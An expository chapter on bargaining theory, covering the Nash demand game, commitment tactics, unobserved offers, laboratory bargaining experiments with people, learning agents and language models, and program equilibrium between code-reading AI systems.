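In Nash's 1953 model, the parties first choose threats and then state their demands simultaneously. If the pair of demands lies in S, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise they carry out their threats and get d. Theorists call the demand stage the Nash demand game.

Every efficient and individually rational agreement is an equilibrium of this game. If party 2 demands 3, party 1 does best to demand 6, because it would get less by asking for less and nothing by asking for more. Likewise, 3 is party 2's best reply to 6. Demands of 4 and 4 are also best replies to each other, and so are 8 and 2. Total disagreement can be an equilibrium too. If party 1 demands 9 and party 2 demands 7, neither can get anything by changing its own demand alone. This equilibrium is not very plausible, since a demand of 9 can never succeed and party 1 would risk nothing by asking for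 6 instead.

A more plausible failure can occur when each party is unsure what the other will demand. Suppose party 1 demands 4 with probability 3/4 and 6 with probability 1/4, while party 2 demands 3 with probability 2/3 and 4 with probability 1/3.

- By demanding 4, party 1 gets 4 for certain. By demanding 6, it gets 6 with probability 2/3, which is also worth 4.
- By demanding 3, party 2 gets 3 for certain. By demanding 4, it gets 4 with probability 3/4, which is also worth 3.

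Neither party could do better by changing its demand, so this is an equilibrium. One time in twelve, party 1 demands its Nash payoff, party 2 demands its egalitarian payoff, and both get nothing, even though they know S, d, each other's preferences and the probabilities. Their expected payoffs are (4, 3), although (5, 3.5) is available.

### Nash's smoothing argument

Nash wanted to select one of the many equilibria. He "smoothed" the game so that demands slightly outside S might still succeed, then let the smoothing vanish. Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi (2026) note in *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* that Nash gave no explicit smoothing function. Eric van Damme later supplied a precise version, which Duman and Trockel (2020) restate and extend in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*.

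Let h(x, y) be the probability that the demands x and y are compatible. It equals 1 inside S and falls quickly but continuously outside S. With d at (0, 0), party 1's expected payoff is x·h(x, y) and party 2's is y·h(x, y).

1. Find the pair of demands at which x·y·h(x, y) is largest.
2. With y held fixed, this x also maximises x·h(x, y), because y is only a constant factor. Party 1 is therefore making its best reply. The same holds for party 2, so the pair is an equilibrium.
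3. As the uncertainty about S vanishes, h drops to almost 0 just outside S. The pair must then approach the point of S with the largest product xy, which is the Nash solution.

Van Damme proved that the Nash solution is the only equilibrium of the demand game that has equilibria of the smoothed game close to it, whatever the exact shape of h.

To see why the other agreements are less stable, suppose the parties are at (4, 4) and one of them raises its demand so that x + 2y exceeds 12 by 0.12. Party 1 would be raising its demand by 3% and party 2 by only 1.5%, at the same risk of breakdown, so party 1 has more reason to push. At (6, 3), the same excess adds 2% to either party's demand. Rasmusen gives a similar explanation of his model of toughness, in which the party with the larger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less incentive to be tough.

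As long as some uncertainty remains, the parties' demands can be incompatible. Duman and Trockel use the function h = exp(−(g − 1)²/ε) outside S, where g is the factor by which the demands exceed S and ε measures the uncertainty. In equilibrium, the parties demand g times their Nash payoffs, with g(g − 1) = ε.

| ε | Demands in the standard example | Probability of a clash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | (6.6, 3.3) | 8.7% |
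| 0.0101 | (6.06, 3.03) | 1.0% |

The parties could avoid the risk by demanding 6 and 3, which are certain to be compatible. Each asks for a little more because the extra payoff is worth a small chance of getting nothing.

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa accepted the mathematics of this argument but, as Duman and Trockel report, could not see why it was relevant. Duman and Trockel also show that a similar test, in which the parties' payoffs depend on different powers of h, supports every weighted Nash solution. To arrive at (7.2, 2.4), for instance, party 1 must act as if its chance of success were h^0.83, and party 2 as if it were h^1.25. One interpretation is that party 1 considers it safer to exceed S than party 2 does. If so, Nash's argument selects his solution only for parties who already agree about the risk.

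The form of the smoothing matters as well. Reulke and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the distance from the permitted set, rather than multiplying payoffs by a probability. When two players divide a dollar and the penalty is steep enough, neither exceeds the limit, and every division remains an equilibrium. Reulke and colleagues also let each player insist on a minimum share and on leaving part of the dollar unused. If these requirements cannot all be met, the game has no equilibrium in the usual sense. Their method still yields infinitely many solutions, but each violates both players' requirements.

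### Bargaining over the solution itself

Parties who disagree about solutions might agree on a way to settle that dispute. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) describes a game in which the parties propose bargaining solutions instead of payoffs.

1. Each party names a solution and demands the payoff that this solution gives it in S.
2. If the demands are compatible, the negotiation ends.
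3. If not, the parties discard every outcome that gives either of them more than it has just demanded. They then apply the same two solutions to the remaining set.

Suppose party 1 proposes the Nash solution and party 2 the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Their first demands are 6 and 3.6, which are incompatible. After the discarding, party 1 can hope for at most 6 and party 2 for at most 3.6. The Nash solution is still (6, 3), by IIA. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on the most each party can hope for, so it moves to (5.45, 3.27). Party 2 now demands 3.27, then 3.13 in the next round, and its demands keep falling towards 3, which is what it would have received by proposing the Nash solution.

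A party that proposes the Nash solution never has to lower its demand in this procedure, because discarding the other outcomes does not change the Nash solution. Van Damme concludes that the parties end up with their Nash payoffs.

The conclusion depends on which solutions the parties may propose. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* admits only solutions that satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and risk sensitivity, which requires that a party not lose when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. This rules out the egalitarian solution, which is not scale-invariant. If party 2 could propose it, the procedure would not resolve the original dispute. After the parties discard every outcome that gives party 1 more than 6 or party 2 more than 4, both (6, 3) and (4, 4) remain. The egalitarian solution, like the Nash solution, satisfies IIA, so the parties repeat their demands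 forever. The same happens if party 1 proposes the weighted Nash solution that gives it 7.2, which is not symmetric, and party 2 proposes the ordinary Nash solution. Van Damme's procedure can therefore settle disputes between parties who accept his four axioms, but not disputes about the axioms.

The procedure is not neutral either. Suppose each party instead secures the smaller of the payoffs it would get under the two proposed solutions, and the parties then apply both solutions again with these payoffs as the new disagreement point. The Nash and egalitarian solutions both give party 1 at least 4 and party 2 at least 3. From (4, 3), the two solutions are (5, 3.5) and (4.67, 3.67), so the parties can now count on (4.67, 3.5). Further rounds approach (4.8, 3.6), which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution of the original problem. This procedure settles the original dispute, but parties who can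 foresee the outcome of each procedure have as much reason to argue about the procedure as about the payoffs.

### Commitments that collide

Parties may also be unable to give way because they have deliberately bound themselves to a demand. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observes that if both parties know which agreements are better for them than none, nothing in the situation itself determines which one they will reach. At any such agreement, at least one party would have accepted less, and the other knows it. Schelling therefore explains the outcome by the parties' tactics, above all their attempts to make their own retreat impossible.

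Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The tactic fails if the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

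The first party to bind itself wins, as long as the other learns of this before making its own commitment. Schelling imagines two people negotiating a sale by letter, where each commitment takes effect at signing but is known to the other person only when the letter arrives. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they are bound to incompatible positions and there is no sale, even though both followed a sensible plan and neither lied or misjudged what the other wants.

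Commitments usually need a rationale, and this need connects Schelling's argument to bargaining solutions. A union can hardly convince an employer that it will strike for $2.07½ an hour but not for $2.02¼. It can do so more easily by committing to a principle, such as profit sharing, from which $2.07½ follows. Similarly, a party that has publicly staked its reputation on equal gains can make a demand of 4 credible, but accepting 3.5 would discredit the principle.

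After their commitments clash, both parties want to undo them, but they disagree about how, since each way leads to a different agreement. Schelling suggests that a party can help its opponent by finding an interpretation of the opponent's principle that allows a moderate concession. He also warns that two parties may be unable to collaborate in undoing a commitment even when both would gain from it.

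According to Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023), Vincent Crawford in 1982 and Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen in 2008 developed Schelling's theory in models without repeated rounds of negotiation. To see how attempts at commitment can lead to impasse, suppose each party in the standard example can try to commit itself, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability q. Party 1 would commit itself to 8 and party 2 to 5, each leaving 2 for the other. If only one is committed, the other gives in. If neither is, they agree on (6, 3). If both are, they get nothing.

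Suppose party 2 tries to commit itself. If party 1 commits itself, it gets 8 instead of 6 when party 2's attempt fails, a gain of 2, and 0 instead of 2 when that attempt succeeds, a loss of 2. Party 1 therefore tries to commit itself if q is below 1/2. The gains and losses are the same for party 2. With q = 0.4, both try, and they reach an impasse 16% of the time. Their expected payoffs are (4.56, 2.76), so both would be better off if neither could commit itself.

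If q is above 1/2, a party wants to attempt to commit only if the other does not, so the parties face a new dispute about who gets to commit. Schelling points out that someone who is known to be unreachable has an advantage, because news of the other's commitment cannot deter him. Fear of impasse also deters less when demands are extreme. If party 2 would commit itself to almost 6, party 1 would get almost nothing by giving in, so it has almost nothing to lose by committing itself too.

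### Costly concessions and the Kalai solution

Dutta makes this dependence on demands central to a model in which two parties divide a pie of size 1. They state their demands at the same time. If the demands exceed the pie, each party decides whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other has left for it. A party that accepts also incurs a penalty, which rises with the amount it concedes. If both stick, they start a new round after a delay.

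A single round shows how this narrows the range of agreements. Suppose the parties are about to give party 1 the share z. Party i loses kᵢ per unit it concedes, and both parties get 0 if neither concedes. Party 1 considers asking for t more.

1. If party 2 concedes, it gets 1 − z − t and pays k₂t. It therefore prefers conceding to a payoff of 0 if t is below (1 − z)/(1 + k₂).
2. Party 1 must also be unwilling to back down itself. It could still get z − k₁t by conceding, so it sticks to its demand only if t is above z/k₁.
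3. If some t satisfies both conditions, party 1 can force a concession, and the original agreement is not an equilibrium. The same test applies to party 2.

The agreements that survive are those for which z/(1 − z) lies between k₁/(1 + k₂) and (1 + k₁)/k₂.

| Cost per unit conceded (party 1, party 2) | Possible shares for party 1 |
|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 0.500 to 0.750 |
| 20, 10 | 0.645 to 0.677 |
| 200, 100 | 0.664 to 0.668 |

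As the concession costs rise, the range shrinks to a single division proportional to those costs, here two to one. The party that finds it harder to back down gets more. In the full model with repeated rounds, Dutta obtains a similar limit, but the proportion also depends on the parties' patience. This limit is Kalai's proportional solution, which becomes the egalitarian solution if the parties are equally patient and face the same concession costs.

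This gives party 2 in the original dispute a strategic argument for demanding 4, while party 1 can cite Nash's smoothing argument for demanding 6. Dutta also notes that models of commitment based on alternating offers lead to the Nash solution. Strategic models can therefore settle the dispute only if the parties agree which model describes their negotiation.

Immediate agreement in Dutta's model requires a further assumption, renegotiation-proofness, which he uses to represent parties who are familiar with each other. It rules out equilibria in which the parties follow a plan that both would rather replace. Without it, there are equilibria in which the parties make incompatible demands at first and stick to them, but only for a limited time, and they always end up dividing the whole pie. In some of these equilibria, they start with extreme demands and gradually soften them.

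### Offers that the other party cannot see clearly

In all of these models, each party eventually sees exactly what the other demands. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) studies cases where a party does not. For example, the United States might have to decide whether to respond to a Chinese installation on a contested island without knowing whether it is civilian or military.

In the model, a claimant claims a share x of a pie of size 1, where x can exceed 1. A responder sees only a noisy signal of x. If he accepts, the claimant gets x and he gets 1 − x, which is negative if x is above 1. If he rejects, both get 0. Both know each other's preferences, and the pie is perfectly divisible.

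There is always an equilibrium in which the claimant claims too much and the responder rejects everything. If the signal is informative enough, there are also equilibria in which the responder sometimes accepts. In all of them, the claimant claims exactly the whole pie, which leaves the responder indifferent between accepting and rejecting. In the best of these equilibria, the responder accepts whenever the signal is below some cutoff.

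The responder cannot always accept, because the claimant would then take more than the whole pie. The claimant also cannot avoid the conflict by taking slightly less. If the responder expected a claim below 1, he would accept after every signal, and the claimant would have a reason to take more. She cannot solve this by telling him that her claim is modest, because she would say so whatever she claimed.

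The risk of conflict falls to zero as the signal becomes perfect. Suppose the signal equals the claim plus a normally distributed error. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the responder rejects the claim about 30% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.1, he accepts signals up to about 1.17 and rejects the claim 4.5% of the time. With 0.01, he rejects it only 0.3% of the time.

Wolitzky argues that none of Fearon's rationalist explanations for war covers this case. The responder lacks information about what the claimant has done, not about her preferences or strength. The result depends on the claimant being able to take more than the responder would knowingly accept. That assumption is realistic for hidden military installations or pollution, but less so for a written contract that both parties can read.

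If the parties play the game repeatedly and both see the signal, the responder can deter aggressive claims by always starting a conflict after certain signals. If only the responder sees the signal, a large class of his strategies cannot deter the claimant, although patient parties can make rejection rare in each period. In the version of the model where a rejection leads to permanent conflict, the probability that conflict has begun still approaches 1 over time, because the small risk in each period accumulates.

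Wolitzky finds that when parties take turns making claims, each does better, in a natural class of equilibria, if its own claims are clearer to the other party and if the other's claims are less clear to it. A firm may therefore gain from having skilled lawyers who write clear contracts and a busy chief executive who gives counteroffers little attention.

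## Experiments with people and language models

Both the Nash solution and the standard model of alternating offers imply that two people will agree if they know S and d exactly, can talk freely and can bind themselves to any agreement. In a series of laboratory experiments that closely matched these conditions, people still failed to agree 8% to 33% of the time.

### Bargaining over lottery tickets

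To test a bargaining solution, an experimenter has to know the players' utilities, which nobody can observe directly. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes how Alvin Roth and his collaborators got around this in the late 1970s and early 1980s. They had two players divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of a prize, typically $5 for one player and $20 for the other. If the players did not agree before a deadline, neither got any tickets.

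Each player could win either the prize or nothing. If we give these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0, a player's expected utility equals their chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. If we measure utility in tickets, S is the triangle x + y ≤ 100, and d is (0, 0). The triangle is symmetric, so the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both predict a 50-50 split. So does the egalitarian solution, if we compare the players' gains in tickets. The size of the prizes should not affect the split.

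The players sat at separate terminals, where they could send messages and binding proposals at any time. They could not identify themselves, and in some versions they could not reveal their prizes. A player accepted a proposal by sending the same numbers back.

### Information that should not matter

In the first experiment, all players knew their own prizes, but only some knew the other player's. Almost all the pairs without this information split the tickets equally. When both players knew both prizes, the one with the $5 prize often asked for and got more than half of the tickets. These agreements averaged about halfway between an equal split and the split that equalises expected winnings. An 80-20 split would give each player expected winnings of $4, so the halfway point is 65 tickets for the $5 player, which gives that player expected winnings of $3.25 and the other $7.

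In Nash's model all these pairs face the same problem, because S and d are the same. The results therefore count against welfarism as a description of how people bargain, and against scale invariance, under which a larger prize only changes the unit of utility. The players seem to have compared their gains in dollars, then compromised between equal winnings and equal numbers of tickets.

The second experiment tested whether any number would have had this effect. The prizes were now chips, which each player could later exchange for money in private.

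| What players knew about the other's prize | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Close to 50-50 |
| Its size in chips | Close to 50-50 |
| Its size in chips and its value in dollars | About halfway to equal expected winnings |

In the first experiment, knowing the other player's prize in chips is equivalent in game theory to knowing it in dollars, because the players' strategies and payoffs in tickets are the same. Yet information about chips hardly affected the agreements, unlike information about dollars. Roth and his collaborators attributed the difference to what money means to people outside the laboratory.

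In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) then tested how each player's information affected the agreements. Either both players knew both prizes, neither did, or only one did. In half of the conditions, the players also knew who had this information. The agreements depended mostly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. When that player did, the agreements moved more than halfway from an equal split towards equal expected winnings; otherwise they stayed around 50-50.

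The players did not simply try to be fair. When only the $20 player knew both prizes, and both players knew this, the $20 player usually refused to reveal the larger prize. Many $5 players suspected the deal was unfair, but most of them accepted half of the tickets. An equal split was the only principle both players could apply with the information they shared. Crawford thinks the $5 players accepted it to avoid the risk of getting nothing. This supports Schelling's view that a demand needs a rationale the other party can recognise.

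### When two norms apply

Disagreements were most common when both players knew enough to apply more than one norm, or when they did not know what information the other had. Roth explained this using the demand game's mixed-strategy equilibria, in which the players choose their demands at random.

Suppose both players know the prizes, and each considers only an equal split of the tickets and an equal split of expected winnings. The $5 player then demands either 50 or 80 tickets, and the $20 player demands either 50 or 20. Any unclaimed tickets go to waste.

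As in the earlier demand game example, each player's two demands must be equally good. The $20 player therefore demands 20 with probability 5/8, which makes the other's demand for 80 worth 80 × 5/8 = 50. The $5 player demands 50 with probability 2/5, which makes the other's demand for 50 worth 50 × 2/5 = 20. They fail to agree with probability 3/5 × 3/8 = 22.5%. If neither knows the other's prize, only the equal split of tickets is available, so they have nothing to disagree about. According to Crawford, equilibria of this kind give disagreement rates close to those in the three experiments, but a later, more comprehensive experiment cast doubt on the explanation.

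The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed measuring how strongly two parties' interests conflict by the share of all possible pairs of demands that are not feasible. In the standard example, party 1 can demand up to 8 and party 2 up to 6, and a third of these pairs lie outside S. Malouf and Roth (1981), in *Disagreement in Bargaining*, found that the measure predicted well how long people took to agree, but not how often they failed to agree. In Roth's ticket games, too, the rate of failure varied between information conditions, although the feasible set was always the same.

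### Waiting for the deadline

In 1988, Roth, Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker pointed out another pattern that simple theory does not predict. People in these experiments made most of their agreements just before the deadline. Lawsuits follow a similar pattern. In a sample that Williams described in 1983, 70% of the cases settled in the 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day itself.

In the model of alternating offers, the parties lose by delaying and they agree at once. In the ticket games, players lost almost nothing by waiting, as long as they agreed before time ran out. A player who made the last possible offer could also present it as final, so both players had a reason to wait. Crawford therefore treats a whole conversation as a single round of the demand game, in which each player demands the smallest share they would accept at the deadline.

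Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019), in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, varied time pressure in a game designed to make players think of a two-thirds to one-third split. The players' first proposals, concessions and settlements were very similar at different levels of pressure.

### Learning agents with different ideas of fairness

Two companies that train negotiating software separately may face a version of the ticket players' problem. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues tested this with simple learning agents in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). In one of their games, two agents repeatedly choose between actions B and S. If both choose B, the first agent gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

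B gives the agents the largest total payoff, and S gives the highest smaller payoff. If the agents could toss a coin that both can see, they could also get (3, 1.5) on average, which is the Nash solution. An agent trained to maximise the total always chooses B, while an agent trained to maximise the smaller payoff always chooses S. When these two agents play each other, both get nothing, although neither gains from the other's loss.

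Stastny and colleagues used two learning algorithms. One, a generalised form of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, works as follows.

1. The designer chooses a welfare function, which scores outcomes by how good they are for the two agents together. Stastny and colleagues used the total payoff in some runs, and in others the total minus a penalty for inequality.
2. The agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises this function and a punishment policy that minimises the other agent's payoff.
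3. During play, the agent cooperates until it detects that the other is cheating, then punishes it for a while.

The other algorithm, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), has no explicit welfare function. Each agent accounts for how its own behaviour will change what the other agent learns.

The researchers trained agents in pairs, then matched agents from different pairs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins, which have only one obvious way to cooperate, the new pairs usually cooperated. In games with several efficient outcomes, the new pairs did slightly worse than the original ones if the agents shared a notion of welfare, and much worse if they didn't.

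In the second game, the agents also collect coins. They can pick up a cooperation coin only by moving onto it together, which gives them the largest total payoff but favours one of them. An agent can collect a disagreement coin alone if it has the right colour. To limit inequality, the agents should sometimes let the one that gains less from cooperation take a disagreement coin without punishment. The table gives the results for tit-for-tat agents. A score of 1 means that a pair did as well as possible according to at least one of the two welfare functions, and 0 means that the agents prevented each other from collecting anything.

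| First agent's aim | Second agent aims for total | Second agent aims for less inequality | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different aims do very badly in one arrangement (0.12) and well in the other (0.92), probably because the game favours one of the two positions. If the favoured agent aims for the total and the other for less inequality, each expects more than the other will concede. If they swap aims, each expects less, and their policies are compatible. The same thing happened in the standard example when the parties swapped the Nash and egalitarian solutions.

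In experiments by Stastny and colleagues, punishment made the clash worse because agents treated some of their partners' moves as cheating when the partners were only following a different impartial standard. Agents that accept either standard avoid this mistake by first checking whether the other agent's behaviour fits another standard on their list. If it does, they pick again from the list at random. In the B and S game, such agents failed to coordinate only when their lists shared no standard.

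A stubborn partner can exploit this flexibility. Suppose agent 1 would eventually switch to S if agent 2 kept choosing it. Agent 2 can then get 2 by insisting on S, so it has no reason to accept the 1 it would get from B. If agent 1 wants always choosing B to be an equilibrium, it must make sure that agent 2 cannot gain by insisting on S. But then agent 1 will not reach (2, 2) with an agent that always chooses S. Stastny and colleagues conclude that the agents cannot be both safe from exploitation and able to cooperate with every reasonable partner.

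The evidence for LOLA is weaker than the evidence for the tit-for-tat agents. In the asymmetric coin game, LOLA mostly produced agents that favoured equality, so the pairs that the researchers classed as mismatched were quite similar and did little worse than the others. The researchers also discarded some training runs, including ones in which agents that were meant to maximise the total payoff learned the equal outcome instead. All the agents knew each other's payoffs, so private information cannot explain their failures.

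### Language models that agree on poor contracts

Language models can discuss terms in ordinary language, which might help them find a compromise. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on AgenticPay, a set of 160 negotiations about online purchases, food deliveries, taxi rides and apartment rentals. Some negotiations involve one buyer and one seller, and others involve several of each. In most tests, the same model played every buyer and every seller.

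The parties negotiate a price and other terms, such as the length of a lease. A lower price helps the buyer exactly as much as it hurts the seller, but changing the other terms can make both better off. If a longer lease is worth $300 to a landlord and costs a tenant $100, both gain $100 by extending the lease and reducing the total rent by $200. Neither side knows how much the other values each term, so they have to find such trades by talking.

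If the buyer and seller reach no deal, both get a utility of 0. Since the price transfers utility one to one, all three main solutions predict that a fully informed buyer and seller negotiating alone will maximize their joint gain and split it equally.

| Model | Ran out of time | Average rounds | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 5.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 4.5 | 35.6 |
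| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 6.6 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 5.7% | 3.2 | 25.1 |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 3.2 | 22.9 |

The models rarely timed out, and unlike the people in Roth's experiments, they usually settled long before the 20-round limit. A negotiation can also fail because a contract would leave one side worse off than no deal, so the timeout rate may not include every failure.

The score rewards reaching efficient, even contracts quickly. On average, the models' agreements achieved only 57% to 67% of the largest possible joint gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the efficient edge most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, but many of these gave one side much more than the other. GPT-5.4 came close in 14.5%. For every model, at most 8.9% of agreements were both nearly efficient and reasonably even. The standard for evenness was lenient, since a contract on the efficient edge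 passed if each side got at least about 28% of the gain.

We cannot directly compare these failures with those of Roth's players. Every full division of 100 tickets is efficient, so his players could waste tickets only by disagreeing or leaving some unclaimed. In AgenticPay, two parties can agree quickly and still lose a third of the possible gain because neither learned which terms mattered to the other. A low rate of disagreement is therefore weak evidence of efficiency when there are many terms to settle. Part of the loss may also be unavoidable, because the efficient edge is calculated assuming full information, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that parties with private information sometimes cannot reach it.

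The models' average score fell from 36.4 in negotiations between one buyer and one seller to 30.7 when there were several buyers or sellers. Before each message, the models wrote private notes estimating the lowest or highest price the other side would accept. Without these notes, Qwen3-VL's score was 3.5 points lower in one-to-one negotiations and 5.7 points lower in larger markets, where a negotiator also has to consider the other side's alternatives.

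Liu and colleagues also ran a small test of hidden demands. A buyer following a fixed script offered the full asking price but added an extreme condition in the text, such as the right to a refund for a century. As sellers, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL consistently noticed and refused these conditions. This result is relevant to Wolitzky's argument that a party may claim more than the whole pie if the other cannot see the claim clearly. However, the buyer did not try to disguise the condition better after a refusal.

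### People and machines in the same trading game

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models the same bargaining problems in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. Groups of three players traded coloured chips. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Everyone valued a green chip at $0.50, but each player had private values for the other colours, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, the first player can trade it for the second player's green chip, which gains the first player $0.30 and the second $0.40.

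Each player made three proposals, which the others could accept or refuse. The researchers recruited 216 people online and paid each a bonus equal to any increase in the value of their chips in one of their two games. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024, then played from the same starting positions, as did a program that estimated the other players' values from their decisions and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. People played only with other people, and each model or program played only with copies of itself.

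With three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest total gain possible without making anyone worse off, and GPT-4o achieved 62%. The specially written program achieved 74% to 80% across the different versions of the game, while Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45%. This maximum assumes full information, so even ideal players might not reach it.

People and GPT-4o achieved similar totals but bargained differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more, sometimes five chips for one, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. An early trade often left a model without the chips it needed for a better trade later. The program asked for more than it offered, and the others often refused.

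The program's success shows that frequent refusals need not be inefficient. The players had nine turns, so a refusal usually did little harm and helped the others learn what a player would accept. In the earlier example of a single final offer before a war, a refusal would have destroyed at least a fifth of the prize. Players could also keep their original chips if they refused a trade.

### Fallbacks, partners and stakes

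In the ticket, contract and chip experiments, players who did not reach a deal gained nothing. The experimenters did not improve one player's fallback while keeping the possible agreements the same, so their results do not measure how strongly agreements depend on the disagreement point. Roth's experiments do show that agreements can change a lot when the disagreement point stays the same.

An experimenter could adapt AgenticPay to measure how d affects language models. Suppose a buyer and a seller can share a gain of 1, and the buyer receives 0.2 if they fail to agree. The buyer should get 0.6 if this payment is a disagreement payoff, but 0.5 if it is an outside option. The experimenter could test whether models treat the two kinds of fallback differently, and could also raise the fallback until no deal was worthwhile.

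Liu and Qian's experiments also provide little evidence about negotiators with different norms. A model that bargains with a copy of itself is likely to share its partner's idea of a reasonable deal, much like the agents that Stastny and colleagues trained together. Those agents failed when they met partners with a different training history. People who use the same model may also introduce differences through their instructions. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which outcomes varied more when people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated on their behalf than when people negotiated directly.

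The stakes were low too. Roth's players risked losing a chance at $5 or $20, and the people in the chip game earned about $12 on average, including a fixed $4. The language models had only the goals and private values that their prompts gave them. Stastny and colleagues' coin game came closest to conflict, with agents punishing each other by blocking every coin. But they lost only future gains, whereas parties in a war can also destroy what they already have. The risk of such destruction could make negotiators more careful to avoid a breakdown, but it could also make threats more profitable, as it does in Nash's threat game.

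## AI systems that can commit themselves

The language models in these experiments had access only to what their partners wrote or proposed. Future AI systems may be able to inspect each other's code, verify each other's commitments and make their own commitments depend on what they find. Some people infer that capable systems will avoid wasteful conflict, but others reply that two such systems can still bind themselves to incompatible demands.

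### Programs that read each other

The standard model comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004). Each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before choosing an action, or probabilities for several actions. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

Tennenholtz begins with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most the payoff from mutual defection. Neither player gains by switching, even though they play only once and no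 court can enforce a deal.

The same method works in other games. Like the devices for conditional disclosure, matching programs carry out a shared target and punish any player who deviates. Tennenholtz proves that they can support any target that gives each player at least its threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible.

If neither party in the standard example can do anything worse than refuse to agree, the threat point is (0, 0). Every agreement on the sloping edge from (0, 6) to (8, 2) can then be a program equilibrium, and so can a wasteful agreement such as (1, 1). If the parties can also attack, the range can include agreements that are worse for one party than the disagreement point d. In the earlier threat example, both parties would get 2 by leaving, but party 1 can hold party 2 to −3 by attacking. Programs could therefore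 support an agreement that gives party 1 all 10 units.

In Tennenholtz's model, each program randomises separately, which limits the lotteries they can use. In the game of B and S that Stastny and colleagues gave their learning agents, a shared coin toss between the two good outcomes gives expected payoffs of (3, 1.5). If each program tosses its own coin, their choices differ half the time, and the expected payoffs fall to (1.5, 0.75). According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Kalai and colleagues later proved a similar theorem for correlated play, in which the players' actions can depend on a common random signal.

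Requiring an exact match is as fragile here as it was for the disclosure devices. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead used programs that search for proofs about what the other program will do. These can cooperate with programs written differently, but never with one that defects. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that simulates its opponent and responds to the result, with a small chance of cooperating outright so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study this type of program further and note that it responds in the same way to any two opponents that behave identically.

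None of these improvements settles a dispute between programs with different targets, such as (6, 3) and (4, 4).

### The case for expecting agreement

DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents* sorts the causes of conflict between rational agents into three kinds: inability to commit, private information that someone does not disclose, and miscoordination, where the parties choose strategies from different equilibria. Conditional commitments remove the first cause. For example, the two states that fought because one would soon be stronger could instead submit programs that divide every later pie equally. Conditional disclosure can remove the second cause if the disclosures are verifiable.

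That leaves miscoordination, about which those who expect capable agents to avoid conflict make two arguments. One is that such agents will reason alike. If both parties use the same procedure to choose their programs, and it selects the Nash solution for party 1, it will do the same for party 2, and their demands of 6 and 3 will be compatible. An agent that knows this can treat its own choice as determining both choices, even if the two never communicate. Decision theories that permit this reasoning are often called acausal, because neither choice causes the other.

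The other argument is that agents can make unfair demands unprofitable without always fighting over them. Suppose party 2 thinks (4, 4) is fair. If party 1 demands more than 4, party 2 accepts with a probability just low enough that party 1's expected payoff is slightly less than 4.

| Party 1 demands | Party 2 accepts with probability | Party 1 expects | Party 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
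| 5 | just under 4/5 | just under 4 | just under 2.8 |
| 6 | just under 2/3 | just under 4 | just under 2 |
| 8 | just under 1/2 | just under 4 | just under 1 |

If party 1 cares only about its own payoff and knows of this policy, it has no reason to demand more than 4. But party 1 may sincerely think (6, 3) is fair and refuse to ask for less. The parties then fight about a third of the time, and their expected payoffs are about (4, 2). This is much better for both than the certain conflict if neither gave way, and party 2's policy gives party 1 no reason to exaggerate what it considers fair.

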